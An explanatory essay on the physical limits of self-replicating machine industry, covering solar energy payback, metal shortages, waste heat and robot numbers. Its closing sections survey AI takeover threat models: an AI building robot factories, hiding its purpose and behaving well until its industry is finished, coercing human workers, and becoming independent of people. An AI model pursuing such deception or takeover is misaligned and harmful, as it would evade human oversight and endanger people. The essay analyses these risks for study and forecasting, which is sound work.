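A reader of Binder's essay calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy produces. For gold, the claim is roughly plausible. Ordinary rock contains about 4 grams of gold per thousand tonnes, and mines produce around 3,500 tonnes of gold a year. Matching that output would mean processing nearly 900 billion tonnes of rock, eight times the weight of everything people now extract. At $40 a tonne, that would cost $35 trillion, about a third of the world's yearly income, and separating such thinly spread gold would probably cost far more.

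Binder's general answer to shortages is that manufacturers would use less of scarce materials and switch to others, although his calculations don't include this. That answer works well for gold. Electronics makers use less than a tenth of the supply, and most of the rest becomes jewellery, coins and bars. People already hold about 200,000 tonnes of gold, enough for centuries of electronics at today's rate of use. At 500 times that rate it would last little more than a year, so a very large industry would have to eliminate most of the gold from its designs. Chip makers have begun to do this by using copper for many of the fine wires that connect chips to their packaging.

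### Energy payback

A solar-powered industry also has to wait for its panels to repay the energy that went into them. The energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to yield the energy spent building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An industry that ran on such panels could grow no faster than

growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

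which is 0.1 per day, or one doubling a week. It could reach that speed only if everything else were free and all its energy went into making more panels.

Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. In the fourth part of his series, Binder estimates how this would affect the growth of an automated economy without the offices and other equipment that only human workers need. With the present mix of energy sources, that economy could double in about seven months. If it ran entirely on today's kind of solar farm, doubling would take 17 months. Power generation would take 1.6 years to produce enough electricity to replace its own plant, including everything its suppliers use, while steel mills and machine-tool factories would each take a month or less to replace theirs.

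### A solar grid built to last one year

Ordinary solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive 25 years outdoors. An industry that doubles every few months gains little from such durability, because new panels soon outnumber the old ones. Binder therefore designs a solar grid to last one year.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. A square metre weighs 100 grams and takes about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts, day and night together, so the panel alone would repay its energy in

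4,100,000 joules / 40 watts = 102,500 seconds, or 1.2 days

The rest of the grid takes much more energy to build than the panels. With cables, voltage converters, batteries and a 1,000 km power line included, construction takes 0.9 megajoules per watt delivered, and the time needed to recover that energy rises to about 10 days. Nearly half of the energy goes into the long power line. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste about 45% of the electricity put into them, but their main ingredient costs almost nothing.

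The grid also needs factories, which take energy to build. An aluminium smelting pot, for example, has to run for 16 days to make aluminium that embodies as much energy as the pot itself. After including this energy and the time it takes to build each factory, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in 16 days. If materials also spent up to 12 days in transit or storage between steps, the fastest doubling times for his designs would still be between ten days and a month.

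This limit applies only to energy supply. Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer to multiply, and his own model suggests that they would. If energy were free, the economy that doubles in seven months would still take five and a half months to double, because machine tools and steel would limit its growth. Doubling everything in two weeks would require redesigning the rest of industry as thoroughly as the panels.

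Parts of the grid are also unproven. Nobody makes these double-layer panels on a large scale, and a catalyst in the batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but the design needs it to last a year. The AI model Claude helped design the grid and estimated the size and construction time of the factories. The payback time of 10 days is the most reliable figure, because the energy input is spread over many materials, so an error in any one would change the total only slightly.

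### Enough metal to cover the land

Binder also lists the materials the grid would need at four sizes. The smallest, 18 terawatts, is about as much power as people use now. The largest, 6,000 terawatts (6 petawatts), would need enough panels to cover all the world's land. All masses are in millions of tonnes.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1,000 TW | 6,000 TW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
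| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 at most | no figure |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 |
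| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 |

Caesium reserves would run out once the industry reached about 60 terawatts, and iodine reserves at about 70, which is only three or four times present energy use. Tin and nickel would run short at around 500 terawatts. Binder doesn't mention nickel as a limit, although his own figures imply that it is one.

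If panels covered all the land, the grid would need three and a half times the copper resources in his table, and it would exceed them with less than a third of the land covered. His claim that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land is therefore true only if the industry can also use all the copper that geologists expect to find in future.

Each of these shortages has a possible remedy. The sea contains most of the world's iodine, though extracting it would cost more than mining it. Caesium is found only in the light-absorbing layers, and Binder expects other recipes could leave it out. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so a grid that worked only by day would need hardly any, but it would take 23 days to double instead of 16. Aluminium could replace copper in the cables and converters.

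The table understates the demand for metal in two ways. First, it covers only the grid, not the machines that use its power. At today's scale the grid would contain 16 million tonnes of copper, only 2% of what people have mined. If the rest of industry went on using copper as it does now, it would need all the copper in known and expected deposits once it reached seven times its present size, or about 140 terawatts. Second, the panels last only a year, so a grid that covered the land would need 164 billion tonnes of iron every year to stay the same size, unless the machines recycled the old parts.

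Running short of caesium or copper would hinder the industry without hurting anyone, but running short of land could hurt people, who need it to grow food. About 47 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica is still wilderness. Even if all of it were as sunny as a desert, Binder's panels could gather no more than 1,900 terawatts from it, 95 times present energy use. After about six and a half doublings, the industry would have to float its panels on the sea or start taking farms, pastures and forests.

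### Heat from reactors and solar panels

Recycling can relieve a shortage of metal, and sunlight or fusion can replace fossil fuels. But the planet can lose waste heat only by radiating it into space, so heat may be the last hard limit on an industry that stays on the ground.

All energy from fission and fusion adds to the planet's heat, as does energy from any other fuel. A typical nuclear power station produces about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, and the electricity later becomes heat.

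A solar panel adds heat only from the extra sunlight that its darker surface absorbs. If desert sand reflects 30% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, then where sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre, the panel absorbs an extra 40 watts per square metre, which is as much as Binder's design delivers as electricity. Solar power in a bright desert would thus add about a third as much heat as nuclear power for the same electricity. On the open sea, which already absorbs more than 90% of sunlight, the panels would add almost no heat.

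Heat would limit a fusion-powered industry before a lack of fuel did. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, the deuterium in the oceans would last about 40 years at the growth rate of Binder's industry. The heat from using it would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water after about 16 years.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economic effects of advanced AI, thinks heat is the hardest of the Earth's limits to engineer around. He estimates that the planet could sustain energy use equal to about 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches it. The lower figure is about 10¹⁶ watts, or more than a million watts per person. That could power 50,000 computers per person if each did the work of a human brain and, like the brain, used 20 watts. Shulman expects industry to move into space as it approaches the limit, since the rest of the solar system has room to shed heat and about two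 billion times as much sunlight.

Shulman's limit is too high if the energy comes from fuel. Mullan and Haqq-Misra calculate in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* that using 1.2×10¹⁶ watts, or 7% of the sunlight reaching Earth, would warm the planet by 7 degrees even without climate feedbacks. Estimates by Forster and colleagues imply that fuel-burning industry could use only about 1.2×10¹⁵ watts, or 60 times present human energy use, if it were to cause no more than 2 degrees of warming once the climate had responded. His figure is more plausible for solar power, especially if many of the panels are at sea.

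Both figures are limits for people, not for machines. If the machines could work at 100 °C and nobody restricted them to protect living things, they could use about 11,000 times as much power as people do now before the surface became too hot for them.

### Recent warnings about heat

Several papers and essays about AI warn of this heat limit, but the dates they predict are less reliable than the physics. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would make the Earth's surface as hot as boiling water in 67 years. They took that rate from the recent growth of data centres and applied it to all human energy use.

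Data centres used about 1.5 exajoules of electricity in 2024, compared with 633 exajoules for all human energy use. Growing at 15% a year, they would need 40 years to reach the level where the 67-year calculation starts. A consistent forecast would be closer to 107 years, and that assumes data centres could keep growing that fast.

The starting temperature is also wrong, though this matters less. The formula starts from 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the real average of 288 K shortens the result from 67 years to 62.

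Boiling is a poor threshold because people would die long before the surface got that hot, as the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out. At 15% growth, waste heat would cause the first degree of warming after 22 to 29 years, depending on whether the calculation includes climate feedbacks. The paper starts from the world's whole energy demand, so the post is wrong to suggest that it counts only the energy for running data centres, not for building them.

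In a more careful analysis, Balbi and Lingam conclude that a planet like the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year, whether the energy came from its star or from fuels. The time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so Binder's industry would have less than 20 years by the same calculation.

The weakest of these warnings comes from Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*. They call heat the ultimate bottleneck for AI and describe a maximum rate at which the Earth can safely shed it, but never give a figure for that rate. A warmer planet radiates more heat, and nothing suggests that this is close to a limit, yet they write that the planet already sheds heat at close to its maximum capacity. They also treat solar power as safe without considering that panels darken the ground.

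Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will cool the planet by removing human inefficiency, for example by finding better routes for cargo ships. This would save fuel and reduce carbon emissions, but the direct reduction in waste heat would be too small to matter. Greenhouse gases and other human changes to the air and land now warm the Earth nearly 70 times as much as waste heat does.

### Nine doublings

We can now check the forum claim directly. People use about 20 terawatts, and 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth is about 10,000 terawatts. That is 500 times as much, or almost exactly nine doublings. The table shows how long nine doublings would take at different growth rates.

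| What is growing | One doubling | Nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use, at 2% a year | 35 years | 310 years |
| Automated industry whose owners consume part of the output | 26 months | 20 years |
| Automated industry on solar power with four-hour batteries, before construction delays | 18 months | 14 years |
| Automated industry, Binder's main estimate | 14 months | 11 years |
| One-year solar grid, if nothing but energy limited growth | 16 days | 5 months |

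Binder's industry would reach the ceiling in 11 years, nearly 30 times as fast as people, who would take about 310. The gap would be somewhat smaller in practice, because an existing economy needs time to reorganise. If the first two doublings took 4.3 and 2.3 years, as in Binder's model of this reorganisation, all nine doublings would take about 15 years.

Human industry and self-replicating machines would have changed the Earth equally by then. If the mass of buildings and machines grew in step with energy use, everything built would weigh as much as a layer of concrete about half a metre thick over the whole globe, land and sea, compared with a millimetre today. People would have three centuries to notice the damage and change course if human industry caused it, but governments would have little more than a decade if the machines did.

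### A hundred trillion robots

Davidson and Hadshar, in their note for Forethought, expect energy to run short before raw materials do. They estimate that if machines could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, and each robot ran on 100 watts, as a human body does, the Earth could support a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) robots, or more than 12,000 for every living person.

The figure is too high. Binder assumes that a robot uses about 1,000 watts, which alone cuts the number to ten trillion. Robots also need mines, factories and data centres, which the note explicitly leaves out. People use about 25 times as much power as their bodies do, mostly to run such things. If each 100-watt robot also required 25 times its own power in total, the limit would be about four trillion.

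Materials would run short too. A hundred trillion robots with a kilogram of copper each would contain 100 billion tonnes, nearly 20 times as much as all known and expected deposits hold. They would also be crowded, with about two robots for every three square metres of land. Gathering 10¹⁶ watts with Binder's panels would take 250 million square kilometres, or half the Earth's surface, so most of the panels would have to float on the sea.

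Davidson and Hadshar use the ceiling mainly to argue that robots could become very fast at copying themselves before they ran out of energy. This would hold even if the ceiling were much lower. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so even one trillion would be a ten-million-fold increase. If costs fell with growing production as they have in other industries, the doubling time would shrink from a year to about two days by the time there were a trillion robots, or to about two weeks on their most cautious assumption. The Earth is far more likely to have room for a trillion robots than costs are to keep falling for that long.

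## Machines that kill people without consuming the Earth

The replicators described so far would harm people as a side effect of growing, by eating crops, blocking sunlight or heating the planet. The forum poster suggested a more direct danger, reasoning that since the bots could not outdo humans at changing the Earth, the simplest way for them to destroy humanity would be infection.

### The argument over infection

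Another participant in *How likely is it that a Von Neumann machine destroys the Earth?* objected that disease rarely wipes out a flourishing species. An infection might finish off animals that were already close to extinction. But seven billion people were spread over the world, and natural variation would protect some of them. The rest could develop treatments and change how they lived. A very bad disease might still kill huge numbers of people and hold civilization back for decades.

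The poster answered that machines from a factory would not share a germ's main weakness, its dependence on living hosts. A germ has to multiply in its host and reach another one before the first dies, so very deadly strains tend not to last. The critic replied that the idea no longer sounded simple if it meant making enough machines for seven billion people and assuming that nobody could resist.

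The poster then conceded two problems. The factory would need a lot of resources, and people would probably notice the effort to acquire them and could destroy the factory before it produced any weapons. The machines would also need a power source, because injuring a person takes energy.

The original claim was that shortages would stop the machines before they did more than humans do. The argument in the concession is that the machines need supplies before they can do much at all, and that gathering supplies takes time and attracts attention. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if nothing ever runs out.

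The critic was mostly right about disease. In the first half of the 20th century, an imported disease killed nearly all of the roughly four billion American chestnut trees, yet the species survives, mostly as sprouts from old roots. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar point about people in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

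Vermeer's team still judged a deliberately designed pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat. They thought the main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off. An attack that failed to reach those communities could kill almost everyone else.

### How little would have to change

All human bodies together weigh about 398 million tonnes, or 4×10¹¹ kg. This is the 2021 population of 7.95 billion multiplied by an average of 50 kg, children included, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Elhacham and colleagues estimate that living things weigh about 2.2 trillion tonnes with their water, so if every human died, the mass of life on Earth would fall by about one part in 5,500, or less than 0.02%.

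The forum claim measures machines by how much they change the Earth, and by that measure the death of everyone would count as almost no change. Grey goo would burn so much of what it consumed that it would run out of fuel at a mass of about 2×10¹⁴ kg, roughly 500 times the mass of all human bodies. Goo that weighed as much as humanity would still be nine doublings short of that limit.

Machines could also kill people without touching them, because people need a new harvest every year and the world's grain stores hold only about four months' supply. Small changes have caused famines before. After the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by only about half a degree on average, but summer frosts and rain ruined crops in Europe and North America. The economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous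 five years. Two to three million people died in the famine, largely because prices rose beyond what the poor could pay.

The table compares the point at which each kind of replicator would start to damage harvests with the point at which it would reach its own limit. The figures come from the cases already described. The first row assumes that the machines consume crops and wild plants evenly.

| Replicator | Damage to harvests | The machines' own limit | Limit divided by damage point |
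|---|---|---|---|
| Nanorobots that eat living matter | A tenth of all plants eaten | All plants eaten | 10 |
| Airborne dust | A tenth of direct sunlight blocked, by 3.9×10¹⁰ kg of machines | Carbon in the air runs out at 1.5×10¹⁵ kg | 38,000 |
| Industry that runs on fuel | One degree of warming, at 80 times present human energy use | Surface reaches 100 °C, at 11,000 times present use | 140 |
| Industry that runs on solar panels | Panels fill all 47 million km² of wilderness and start to displace farms | Panels fill all 132 million km² of land | 2.8 |

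The damage in the second column would not kill everyone. Farmers could change crops, and rich countries could eat some of the grain they now feed to animals. But in every row the machines could keep growing well past that point. The dust is the most extreme case, because the amount needed to block a tenth of the sunlight weighs only a tenth as much as humanity.

Vermeer's team reached a similar result for the climate. They concluded that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a smaller mass of these than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. A shortage of materials would not prevent this, but nobody could make that much gas by accident, and anyone who tried would have to escape international monitoring.

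Machines could therefore run out of resources exactly as the poster predicted and still cause a famine on the way.

### What human growth did to wild mammals

Humans have shown that a small fraction of the living world can do great harm to the rest. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) summarises the newest estimate of the damage to wild mammals, by Lior Greenspoon, Ron Milo and colleagues. Since 1850, the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen by about 70%, from some 200 million tonnes to 60 million. Over that period, the mass of humans grew by roughly 700%, or three doublings, and that of domesticated animals by 400%.

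Researchers estimate each species' total mass by multiplying its population by its average weight. For the present-day figures, they had whole-population counts for only about 6% of land mammal species, according to Our World in Data. Those species account for most of the mass, and a statistical model filled in the rest. To estimate past mass, the team combined historical data, population records and models, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Whaling records make the numbers at sea more reliable than the patchy ones on land.

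The 70% figure is approximate. The study's separate figures for 1850, 130 million tonnes at sea and 50 million on land, add up to 180 million rather than 200 million and imply a fall of two-thirds. Nature Asia's summary of the study says only that wild mammals declined by more than half.

Critics have also argued that the present-day figure for land mammals is too low. Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, while the Weizmann estimate for all wild land mammals is about 20 million. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) replied in *Reply to Santini et al.* that about 85% of the higher figure came from ten species, and that the method implied far more animals than specialists think exist. Even if the critics were right about today, their method would probably raise the 1850 figure too, so the decline might not be much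 smaller.

The total for earlier periods is even less certain. Our World in Data gives a loss of roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* warns that public discussion has largely ignored the uncertainty in estimates of mammal numbers before humans.

The evidence is best for marine mammals, whose total mass fell from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly through industrial hunting in the mid-20th century. The lost 90 million tonnes equal about 0.004% of the mass of living things. Whalers killed the whales directly, with a few fleets of ships, and did not need to use up the ocean's plankton or even change it noticeably. The great whales have only partly recovered in the 40 years since governments banned commercial hunting.

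People also hunted on land, but they did much of the damage there by turning habitat into farms and pasture. In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now.

A replicator that was "no more effective than humans" could therefore be a disaster for people. If the human population fell by the same proportion as the total mass of wild mammals did, more than five billion people would die. The comparison is limited because people, unlike whales, could organise a defence. It also shows that other species can survive even a great expansion by one. But most of the wild mammal species that survived were left with much smaller populations, even though humans had no plan to get rid of them.

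The mammals that multiplied along with humans were the ones people found useful. Cattle now weigh slightly more in total than humans do. People are similarly useful to machines for now, because no machine industry can run without them.

### Small machines as a weapon of AI

Some of the people most worried about AI expect that to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI much smarter than humans would probably kill everyone. A page of the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, describes the most likely outcome as the AI consuming the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and killing people in the process.

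*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* argues that an AI could build microscopic factories that kill people without consuming the Earth. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Their ribosomes can assemble a vast range of proteins from the same few building blocks. Algae prove that microscopic self-replicating factories are possible, but they don't show how quickly anyone could design a better one. They also run short of iron in much of the ocean.

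For years Yudkowsky's standard example was an AI that would use biological molecules to build simple machines, use those to build better ones, and end up with self-replicating nanorobots made of diamond-like material, which he called "diamondoid bacteria". A computational physicist who writes as titotal investigated the idea in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) and found little progress towards building such robots.

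Freitas and Merkle led an international effort to build a nanofactory. They planned to assemble complex structures by 2023 and sell working nanofactories by 2030. Almost everyone involved worked on theory. One simulated tool, designed to place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, failed to release them in four attempts out of five, although it always worked in a later simulation. The only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months because its surface is so hard to image that they could not have told whether they had succeeded. They switched to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch.

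titotal concluded that at the current rate of research such nanorobots were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Part of the case is now out of date. The essay says that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and Cowie and colleagues have since done it on silicon. But that is only a first step towards a machine that can copy itself, so titotal's main point about the remaining distance stands.

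The 60-year estimate also assumes that research does not speed up, whereas Yudkowsky expects AI to accelerate it. titotal considers this possibility only for the following decade or so, and without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. titotal argues that even with AI, accurate simulations would take days or weeks, and laboratories would still have to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. One reader replied that weeks or months would not matter to a patient AI that could work undetected. This is a good response to the delay from any one calculation, but a weaker one to the delay from thousands of experiments that each depend on the one before.

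Other readers said the details of diamond didn't matter, because engineered bacteria could be just as deadly. Mirror life makes that a reasonable worry. A third reader compared the exchange to someone warning that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode, and then, after an expert shows that the boilers are sound, saying the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The ship might still sink, but listeners should be somewhat less confident that it will. How much less depends on whether the nanorobots were the reason for the prediction or, as Yudkowsky's defenders say, only an illustration of it.

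*Grey goo is unlikely* points out that machines made largely of something rare would struggle to multiply outdoors. A factory could gather the rare material for them, so the forum poster's factory avoids this resource limit, but it is easier to find.

### Why a hostile AI would need an industry

The post *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute over nanorobots matters less than it seems, because ordinary robot factories that can build more robot factories would be enough to replace human civilization even if molecular machines never work. Davidson and Hadshar write in their note for Forethought that many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. They expect robot factories to come before nanotechnology, partly because some technologies need a lot of experimental equipment. If they are right, an AI could not skip the slow,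 visible stage of building robot factories.

An AI that killed everyone too early would also destroy itself. It runs on chips and electricity, and people make the chips and maintain the power grid. The research group AI Impacts adds that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. An AI that planned to take over their work would have to test first whether it could do all of it, or risk its existence on untested skills. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the goal itself, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to carry on without people.

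Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation organisation METR, calls AI systems without this dependence a "self-sufficient AI population". If every human suddenly died, these systems and their robots could keep repairing power plants, mining quartz and making chips, and so keep copying themselves. In January 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

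The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a conversation between the two. He gives it an under 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Robots break down often, and he expects firms to let cheap, specialised machines do 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Those remaining tasks are scattered around the world, and a person needed at a mine in Chile has to be in Chile. He also suspects that if every chip worker disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks.

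Cotra replies that chip companies have strong reasons to train AI on this kind of knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks control software limits robots more than their bodies do. Neither has decisive evidence, because nobody has yet tried to run a whole industry this way. They disagree widely about dates but agree that AI now depends on a great many people, tens of millions by Cotra's guess.

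This dependence protects people less than it appears to. Cotra notes that AI systems could control the world while people still did essential physical work for them. The dependence also deters only an attacker that wants to survive and judges its own needs correctly. An AI might miscalculate or not care whether it survives, and a human attacker with a self-replicating weapon might not need an industry that lasts. According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

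### Time to respond

Killing people might take very little material, but replacing them would take mines, power stations, chip plants and an enormous number of robots. In Binder's model of a reorganising economy, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year after machines can do all the work. If an AI needed to replace tens of millions of workers, people would have several years to notice what was happening. Self-replicating machines that multiplied quickly outdoors would also give off enough heat to be noticed, but the warning would be much shorter.

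Technology could shrink the build-up. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, warns that factories able to place individual atoms could make new weapons quickly and cheaply from a very small manufacturing base. It treats this danger as separate from grey goo and says there is little agreement on whether such factories are feasible. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* suggests someone could also build the first self-replicating factories in secret, or in an ordinary factory, so growth would be well under way when people found out.

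Being able to see the build-up helps only if people recognize it as a threat. A reader of that post pointed out that an AI whose best route to power was a robot industry would have strong reason to behave well until the industry was finished. It would explain the benefits to investors and governments, and they would pay for the factories. The poster's advice to destroy the factory before it starts making weapons is hard to follow while the factory is making cars and washing machines and enriching its owners.

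Cotra wants researchers to measure how much AI systems depend on people. They would map every step of making and powering these systems, record which steps still need people, and track how many people could die without the systems being affected. She thinks it matters a great deal whether AI systems need a million people or a thousand. If only a few thousand workers were still essential, an AI might not need to replace them, because it could rely on people it had coerced or won over.
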